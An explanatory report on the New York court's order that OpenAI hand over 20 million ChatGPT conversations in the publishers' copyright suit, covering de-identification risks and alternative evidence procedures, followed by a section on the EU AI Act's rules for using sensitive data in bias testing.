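Anthropic's outside researchers never saw the conversations behind their results, but a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news publishers suing it for copyright infringement. The order was partly meant to let the publishers measure how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. The users who wrote those conversations had no part in the case and no chance to object.

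### Why both sides needed users' conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The publishers of the Daily News, Mother Jones, The Intercept and CNET brought similar cases. Much of the dispute is about how many articles OpenAI used for training and how often ChatGPT repeats them to users, which the parties call regurgitation. In January 2024 OpenAI publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug".

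Only records of real conversations can show how often ChatGPT repeats articles to its users. Tests can't settle this, just as they can't settle how often a chatbot flatters people. OpenAI accused the Times of manipulating prompts to make ChatGPT repeat articles, and said people don't use the product that way.

OpenAI's defence also depended on those records. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one factor courts consider is whether the copying harms the market for the original. OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work, which is a claim about users' conversations.

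### From deleted chats to an agreed sample

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep logs it was due to delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. According to *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), the publishers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its logs since the Times sued. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users deleted chats because they had been infringing copyright. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has since restored users' control over their chats.

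The two sides then negotiated a sample. In its later objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) says that the publishers first asked for more than 1.4 billion conversations, then for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The publishers used a list of metadata (details such as dates) to pick the conversations, and OpenAI began removing identifying information from them.

In October, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations connected to the publishers' work. The publishers said this broke an agreement to produce everything, and OpenAI denied making one. Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025 required OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, whether or not it had agreed to. In December, she refused to reconsider and extended the order to authors suing over their books. Stein upheld her rulings on January 5, 2026.

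### Three safeguards and OpenAI's objections

The court relied on three protections for users. It had limited the sample to 20 million of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI was de-identifying the sample, and a protective order restricted what the recipients could do with it.

A protective order lets one side in a lawsuit examine confidential evidence without making it public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) explains that only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts could see the conversations. The lawyers and analysts could not disclose the conversations without permission or use them commercially. OpenAI says it also added controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

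OpenAI objected that its de-identification removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but was not designed to remove private content, such as medical details or confidential source code. It also pointed out that the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own employees' chat logs, partly to protect its journalism. OpenAI also argued that limiting the sample did nothing to protect the people whose chats were in it.

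OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court blocked the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations. The court said a protective order was not enough because the other side would still receive the conversations. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), Stein distinguished the case because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, while the people on the wiretaps had not known they were being recorded.

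This distinction justifies OpenAI's possession of the chats better than it justifies anyone else's. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a divorce has chosen to tell OpenAI about it, but not a newspaper's lawyers.

Stein also rejected the argument that Wang should have chosen the least intrusive method. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, he found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring this. The court therefore ruled that the safeguards were adequate without deciding whether a less intrusive method would have worked as well.

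### Why the publishers rejected a search by OpenAI

OpenAI's offer would have kept nearly all the conversations private. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001–0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample. OpenAI proposed to find these with keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of n words. For everything else, it would use classifiers to sort conversations into categories and report the totals.

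The result of such a search depends on its settings. A search for runs of 16 identical words would find nothing if ChatGPT repeated an entire article but changed every tenth word. A search for runs of five words would catch the copy, but also many ordinary phrases. OpenAI offered to agree on search terms, but the publishers would have had to choose them without seeing what the search missed. Data Privacy and Security Insider makes the more general point that when one party controls the tools and the matching rules, the other cannot check that the results are complete or test a different theory.

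The publishers also worried about revealing their lawyers' strategy, much as AI evaluators worry about revealing their test questions. OpenAI replied that both sides had used the same search methods throughout the case without raising that concern.

Conversations without matches mattered because a chatbot can harm a publisher without copying its text verbatim. A reader who gets a chatbot's summary of an article may no longer visit the newspaper's website. The publishers' experts therefore wanted to know how often people asked about news at all. Wang added that the unmatched conversations were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT.

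OpenAI had a reasonable answer to the last point, because classifiers can count types of use without anyone reading the chats. But if OpenAI ran the classifiers, the publishers would have to trust its judgement about which chats were about news.

### What remains after the names are gone

De-identification works best on records with fixed fields, where names and phone numbers are easy to find. In free text, the story itself can identify the person. OpenAI cited the best-known example. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of them, Thelma Arnold, by combining searches that included landscapers in her town and people with her surname.

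Language models make this kind of detective work easier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and anonymising the comments with a software tool did not reliably prevent such inferences. A few such details may not identify someone, but they can leave very few candidates. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used AI models with web search to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific publications, which in some cases identified the scientist.

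Those scientists had described distinctive research, which gives an attacker many more clues than a request for a pancake recipe does. The risk therefore falls mainly on people who wrote at length about unusual circumstances. Even if only one conversation in 1,000 were identifiable, the sample would contain 20,000 identifiable conversations.

Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law thought re-identification very unlikely in this case. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, could not imagine the publishers' lawyers attempting it. This view is persuasive about the lawyers' behavior, since they had little to gain and would have faced a judge if caught, but it does not address theft or an accidental leak. Users' safety depended mainly on the protective order, because the redaction would not stop a determined reader from identifying them.

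Removing more text from the logs can ruin the evidence. In January 2026 Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them, removing less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). News articles contain many names, and a tool meant to protect users may mask those too. If it masks a name in the middle of a copied 20-word sentence, the longest unbroken run left is about ten words, so a search for 16 matching words in a row will miss the sentence.

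### What the logs showed

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs dated from before the company installed a filter to block regurgitation, so the original sample alone might have understated how often regurgitation used to happen.

On September 4, both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes the evidence in OpenAI's brief:

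| Test | Whose experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million real conversations | OpenAI's | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | OpenAI's | None in more than 68,000 outputs |
| More than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 works | OpenAI's | An average of 2.3% of each work |
| More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | The publishers' | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, averaging under 4.4% of each |

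The 24 cases amount to about one conversation in 830,000. According to the brief, the publishers' own experts found a similar rate for the Times and the Daily News group, and the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words long. Across the full 108 million conversations, the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged cases.

The figures support OpenAI's claim that verbatim regurgitation is rare, at least in the logs that survive. They don't show that the total is small, since at the same rate 20 billion conversations would contain about 24,000 cases. They also don't measure how often a summary replaced a visit to a newspaper's website.

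The publishers dispute the sample. In July 2026 they asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had selected, and concealed for two years that it could search its own data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose. If people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats, the count of 24 would be too low, and searching the surviving logs more carefully would not correct it.

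OpenAI told the Associated Press that the allegations were "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). The sanctions request was still pending in September, and the publishers were holding back their claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs until the court ruled on it. In early November the parties were still waiting for Stein to rule on their September motions (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

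### Inspecting the training data in a locked room

In the same lawsuit, the parties used a stricter arrangement for OpenAI's training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tools for searching this data. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' representatives could examine the data on laptops OpenAI supplied. Wang ordered the parties to set it up.

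Supervision protected OpenAI's data but made the work slow and left the publishers dependent on OpenAI's equipment. According to the News Plaintiffs, the work required numerous cross-country trips and dozens of calls and emails. By November 2024, their legal teams had spent more than 150 hours searching, and then some of their results disappeared. *OpenAI erases evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024) reports that the data OpenAI recovered was too incomplete to trace how it had used the articles. The Times's lawyers said they had no reason to think the loss was intentional. OpenAI says that a change the Times requested to one of the machines wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to rerun its searches.

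Searches of the training data nonetheless became central to the case. The publishers' experts concluded that OpenAI had used 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in dispute, according to OpenAI's brief. For their September motion, the Times and the Daily News group relied only on articles where at least 80% of the three-word sequences appeared in the defendants' copy and the two texts shared 16 consecutive words. They could choose and defend these thresholds because they had examined the data themselves.

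The News Plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI could search its training data all along. If so, the court accepted a costly procedure because it had no independent way to check OpenAI's account of its own tools. In their request for costs, the publishers also mention reviewing "output" material in the sandbox, which suggests they examined at least some of ChatGPT's replies under similar controls.

### Analysis: could the court have exposed fewer conversations?

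The following alternatives are hypothetical, and how well they would have worked is a matter of judgement. Each would have had to give the court evidence about both a very rare event and some common ones.

Verbatim copying is so rare that a random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no cases. Measuring it takes millions of conversations, but software can search them without anyone reading the ones that don't match. Measuring general use takes far fewer. For example, a random sample of 10,000 would usually give the share of conversations about news to within one percentage point. People might need to read some of those, but they would not need access to all 20 million.

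US federal judges can appoint neutral experts. Such an expert could have run confidential searches requested by each side on all 20 million logs and released only the matches. The expert could also have given both sides a smaller, carefully redacted sample for studying general use. This would have answered the objection to a search by OpenAI while exposing far fewer users' chats to the publishers.

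The expert would still have had to show that the search worked. If the expert read 3,000 unmatched conversations and found no missed copies, the search could still have missed up to about 20,000 in the whole sample. A better check would be to plant test records, as auditors of private training do. The publishers could prepare 300 conversations containing altered passages from their articles. If the search missed 1% of such conversations, the test would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one miss, as with OATH's checks of lending decisions.

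The logs could have stayed on a protected computer in a secure room, where the publishers ran their own searches and a reviewer released only totals and relevant passages. This resembles the platform pilots in which researchers sent code to the data. The publishers would have more freedom than if a neutral expert ran the searches, because they could change their approach after each result. A court-appointed host would be safer than the opposing party, given what went wrong in the sandbox when OpenAI owned the room and the machines. The host would also have to keep the publishers' searches secret from OpenAI.

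The two sides could split their texts into overlapping runs of words and compare the runs in encrypted form. LinkedIn's teams used encrypted comparison to match members without showing each other their lists. If the conversations averaged 1,000 words, the logs would contain about 20 billion runs, 1,000 times the number of records LinkedIn matched in under an hour. At the same speed, the search would take up to six weeks on similar equipment, which is tolerable in a case that has lasted nearly three years.

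But it would find only exact matches, so it could not detect close paraphrases or show whether summaries compete with newspapers. It also would not stop OpenAI from leaving conversations out. For this case, encryption would add complexity without solving the main disagreement, and a neutral expert with planted tests looks like the better choice.

All three approaches would have required the parties to cooperate on a detailed procedure. By the publishers' count, their evidence dispute with OpenAI had already involved at least 14 motions and 11 hearings, so Wang had practical reasons to prefer a simple order.

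None of them could have recovered conversations that OpenAI had already deleted. A cryptographic commitment to the logs at the start of the lawsuit would have made later changes detectable, but to preserve the evidence itself, OpenAI would still have had to store chats that users had asked it to delete.

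## The EU AI Act: using sensitive data to test for bias

The European Union's AI Act sets rules in advance for one kind of test, whereas the New York court decided how to handle users' data only after the lawsuit had begun. The Act lets companies use data about ethnicity, health, religion and similar matters to test their AI systems for bias if they meet six conditions. One condition bars outsiders from accessing the data, which makes independent checks harder.

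### Why bias tests conflict with data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can compare its approval rates for men and women under the ordinary rules. But to compare ethnic groups, it needs data that the GDPR normally forbids it to use. As *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explained, the GDPR has no specific exception for detecting bias.

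Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not make it fair. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) gives the example of a Dutch education agency whose AI system used age, education and distance. None of these is a special category of data, but together they can indicate ethnicity. Testing how well they predict it requires knowing the ethnicity of at least some people.

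The GDPR allows a company to use sensitive data with a person's explicit consent, but the consent must be freely given. A job applicant may worry that refusing will count against her. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites arguments that valid consent may be impossible in hiring for this reason.

### Which version of the law applies

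The AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes between a provider, which develops an AI system, and a deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a tool for screening CVs is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. Article 10 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to examine their data for bias. Van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that Article 10(5) let providers collect sensitive data to fulfil this duty.

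Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but on July 27 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced it with Article 4a. The table compares both articles with the European Commission's original proposal.

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
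| When they may use it | When strictly necessary | When "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" outside the high-risk rules | When strictly necessary |
| Who must look for bias | Providers of high-risk systems | Unclear whether the duty would extend to others | Providers of high-risk systems, but only from a later date |

Companies can already rely on Article 4a because it is in a chapter of the Act that has applied since February 2025. The duty to look for bias starts on December 2, 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, says providers should be able to test for bias to prepare for this duty.

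Companies must still obey the rest of the GDPR. The Commission has proposed changes to that law too, but they were still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### The six conditions

Article 4a keeps the conditions from Article 10(5). Each affects what an outside auditor can do.

| Condition | Consequence for an outside auditor |
|---|---|
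| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | Can ask which alternatives the company tried |
| The company limits reuse by technical means and uses up-to-date privacy protection, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) | Can inspect these protections without seeing the data |
| Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it | Can check the access records for gaps |
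| No other party receives or accesses the data | Probably has to work from results alone |
| The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | May arrive after the evidence has gone |
| The company records why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do | Can compare the stated reasons with the test itself |

### Would synthetic or anonymised data do?

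Whether a bias test needs sensitive data depends on the claim being tested. A company can check whether a screening tool marks down foreign-sounding names by submitting invented CVs that differ only in the name, without knowing anyone's ethnicity. But to check whether the tool invites fewer applicants from one ethnic group, it has to know which group the real applicants belong to.

Synthetic records still require sensitive data, because someone has to create them from real records. So do anonymised records, unless another organisation has already published suitable statistics. *Fairness versus privacy*, an article on Erasmus University Rotterdam's website, adds that researchers need real sensitive data even to check whether less intrusive methods work. Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as LinkedIn does with race, may not avoid the restriction, because the GDPR covers data that reveals ethnic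 origin.

Strict necessity should also limit how much data a company collects. With 5,000 people in each of two groups, the sampling error in an approval gap is at most about one percentage point, so a lender with a million applicants would find it hard to justify recording everyone's ethnicity to test whether the gap is below five points.

Companies have little guidance on how to apply the test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that leaving the judgement to providers invites inconsistent or self-serving decisions, and that mistakes could lead to heavy fines. A company that collects ethnicity data may later have to defend that choice to a regulator who thinks public statistics would have been enough, but without the data it may miss discrimination.

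### The ban on sharing

During negotiations in 2023, the European Parliament added a ban on passing the data to third parties. Under the final wording, the data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". This appears to rule out giving the records to an independent auditor. An employer also could not send its applicants' ethnicity to the software company that made its screening tool, even if neither could find the cause of a bias on its own.

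The Act does not define "other parties". The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes firms that process data on a company's behalf. A company could therefore argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not an "other party" either, though this argument is weaker for more independent auditors.

Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, so auditors cannot rely on it to collect their own data. A campaign group could instead recruit volunteers who explicitly consent to share their ethnicity and the decisions they received. The group would not need the company's records, but its volunteers might not be typical applicants.

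Public authorities have stronger powers. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office inspect companies, copy their data and appoint independent auditors. But these powers cover only the systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a provider's own general-purpose model or embedded in very large platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems.

An auditor could still test a claim without seeing the records. The auditor could send code for the company to run and receive only totals, as in the platform pilots, or check a zero-knowledge proof. Both methods depend on the company having recorded people's ethnicity correctly.

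He and colleagues propose splitting each answer between two organisations. Suppose the code for an applicant's ethnicity is 3 and a computer picks the random number 4,182. One organisation stores the sum, 4,185, and the other stores the difference, −4,179. Adding the two numbers and halving the result gives 3, but neither number reveals the code on its own. The organisations can then calculate each group's hiring rate through secure multi-party computation. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses such methods to measure pay gaps across employers.

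The law leaves open whether giving another organisation one of these numbers counts as transmitting sensitive data. In He and colleagues' version, a trusted third party also collects the answers before splitting them, so it handles the original data. If the employer collected the answers under Article 4a, letting the third party handle them would be hard to reconcile with the ban. Splitting the answers on the applicant's device would be safer.

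### What deletion does to the evidence

A company that finds a bias needs to keep the data long enough to check that its correction worked. It must then delete the records, so an auditor who arrives a year later cannot recalculate the original gap. If the system or its applicants have changed, the company also has to collect new data for the next test.

The code, the totals and the access records can remain after the company deletes the data. So can a zero-knowledge proof, if the company produced it before the deletion. An auditor could also watch the test, but would have to be there when it runs.

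*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist that covers whether the company has set a clear retention period and whether its records can be used to verify each deletion. Such records show that the company deleted one copy, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists.

Deletion can also conflict with an investigation, as it did in the dispute over ChatGPT logs. The AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep any data it needs to assess whether they obeyed the Act, but Article 4a's deletion rule has no exception for such an order.

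### Too narrow, or a general permission?

Critics of the original exception thought it was too narrow. It applied only to providers of high-risk systems, although deployers can also introduce bias, for example by using a tool on people unlike those in its training data. The Digital Omnibus largely addressed this objection. It cites tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep certain groups from getting public services.

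The extension allows more tests but does not require them. Article 4a states that deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, have no obligation to look for bias. A company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to test. The ban on sharing and the uncertainty about necessity give cautious companies further reasons to avoid testing.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, supported in principle extending the exception beyond high-risk systems. They accepted that undetected bias can harm far more people than the test does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But to prevent "potential abuse", they wanted to limit the exception outside high-risk systems to cases where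 the likely harm was serious enough to justify using sensitive data. They also asked lawmakers to restore the standard of strict necessity and to give examples.

The final law restored the requirement of strict necessity and included the example about permits. It covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It does not set a separate threshold for how serious the harm must be, so the authorities got most of what they asked for.

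Another fear is that companies will find new uses for the data once they have it. In slides published by CNIL (2023), the French data protection authority, van Bekkum listed this among the arguments against an exception, along with data breaches and a "chilling effect" on people who know that a company holds such information. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that a recruiter would break both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collected sensitive data to correct a bias and then used it for something else.

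Article 4a is therefore a narrow exception on paper. But a company decides for itself whether it meets the conditions, and the article does not require prior approval. How narrow the exception is in practice will depend on whether authorities read companies' written reasons and challenge weak ones.

### Would people share their data?

A legal exception lets a company use sensitive data but does not require anyone to provide it. Usually only applicants themselves know their ethnicity, and they can decline to disclose it. In February 2026, He and colleagues published a survey of what might persuade them to share it.

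They recruited 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed 795 responses. Their first recruits were mostly white, so they added 300 people who were not. The final sample was 60% white, 15% Asian and 15% Black, and 74% had at least a university education. Participants read an introduction to biased hiring systems and secure computation, and had to answer three questions about it correctly before continuing.

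Each participant then chose five times between two ways of running a fairness check, and could reject both. The options varied in seven features, such as payment and where the data would be stored. Participants also ranked the features by importance and rated individual options. The table shows selected average ratings on a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), with 50 as neutral.

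| Feature | Option | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | 40.3 |
| | $1 gift card | 58.9 |
| | $5 gift card | 79.9 |
| Privacy protection | Anonymising and encrypting the data | 76.2 |
| | The same, with the data split between organisations | 86.5 |
| Who stores the data | Specialised commercial company | 56.7 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 72.8 |
| | Research centre | 76.9 |
| Who runs the check | Company that develops hiring systems | 63.5 |
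| | Auditor or regulator | 73.6 |
| What they collect | Demographic data only | 66.7 |
| | Demographic data, hiring decisions and qualifications | 75.3 |

Splitting the data raised acceptance by about 10 points, so people, not just lawyers, appear to value the extra protection. Participants also preferred independent organisations to companies.

Participants' priorities depended on how the researchers asked. When ranking the features directly, participants put privacy protection first and payment last. When they chose between complete designs, payment had the most influence, accounting for 23.6% of the total influence on their choices, compared with 15.1% for privacy protection. Payment could therefore increase participation, but a large payment might pressure someone who is short of money and make their consent less free.

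Participants were more willing to share when the check collected more data, perhaps because they thought it would do more good. Their willingness does not give a company permission to collect the extra data. If the claim concerns only the gap in invitation rates, the company does not need data on people's qualifications, even if they are willing to share it.

Participants who were not white rated basic anonymisation and encryption at 80.2, compared with 73.6 among white participants. People aged 45 and over were more willing to take part without payment than younger people, though their average rating was still slightly below neutral.

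A score of 80 does not mean that 80% of people would share their data, and the study did not require participants to share any for a real fairness check. The participants had signed up to a website that pays people to take surveys, so the results may overstate how much payment matters elsewhere. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had reported their race, which suggests that actual participation can be far lower.

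### How refusals distort a bias test

A bias test is less precise when fewer people share their sensitive data. Suppose a hiring tool invites 40% of group A and 30% of group B to interviews, and each group has 1,000 applicants. If a random 20% of each group share their ethnicity, the sampling error in the ten-point gap is about 4.7 points. If only 5% do, it is about 9.5 points, almost as large as the gap.

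Secure computation has an advantage over differential privacy with small samples because it adds no noise. He et al. cite a finding that fairness measures protected by differential privacy were reliable with 1,000 people at an ε of about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 at an ε of about 0.05.

A larger sample does not help if people's willingness to share their data depends on the decision they received. In the next example, 20% of group A share their data whatever the outcome, but in group B, invited applicants are more willing to share theirs than rejected ones.

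| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invited applicants who share their data | 80 of 400 | 90 of 300 |
| Rejected applicants who share their data | 120 of 600 | 140 of 700 |
| Invitation rate among those who share | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| True invitation rate | 40% | 30% |

The measured gap is less than one point when the true gap is ten. With ten times as many applicants, the result would be just as wrong but would look more certain. If rejected applicants in group B were more willing than invited ones (30% compared with 20%), the test would exaggerate the gap to nearly 18 points.

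A difference between the groups in willingness to take part is less harmful. If 40% of group A and 10% of group B took part, but the outcome didn't affect who did so within either group, both estimated invitation rates would still be right on average. The estimate for group B would be less precise.

The employer knows every applicant's outcome, so it can see that 39.5% of those who shared their data got an interview, compared with 35% of all applicants. But if it reweighted invited and rejected applicants to match the overall rate, the measured gap would still be less than one point, because the employer does not know that the imbalance comes entirely from group B.

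He and colleagues propose a system that collects the data after the hiring process ends. This reassures applicants that their answers cannot affect the decision, but it makes this kind of distortion more likely. If applicants were asked when they apply, they could not react to the result, but more of them might refuse for fear of discrimination, unless an organisation they trust kept the answers from the employer.
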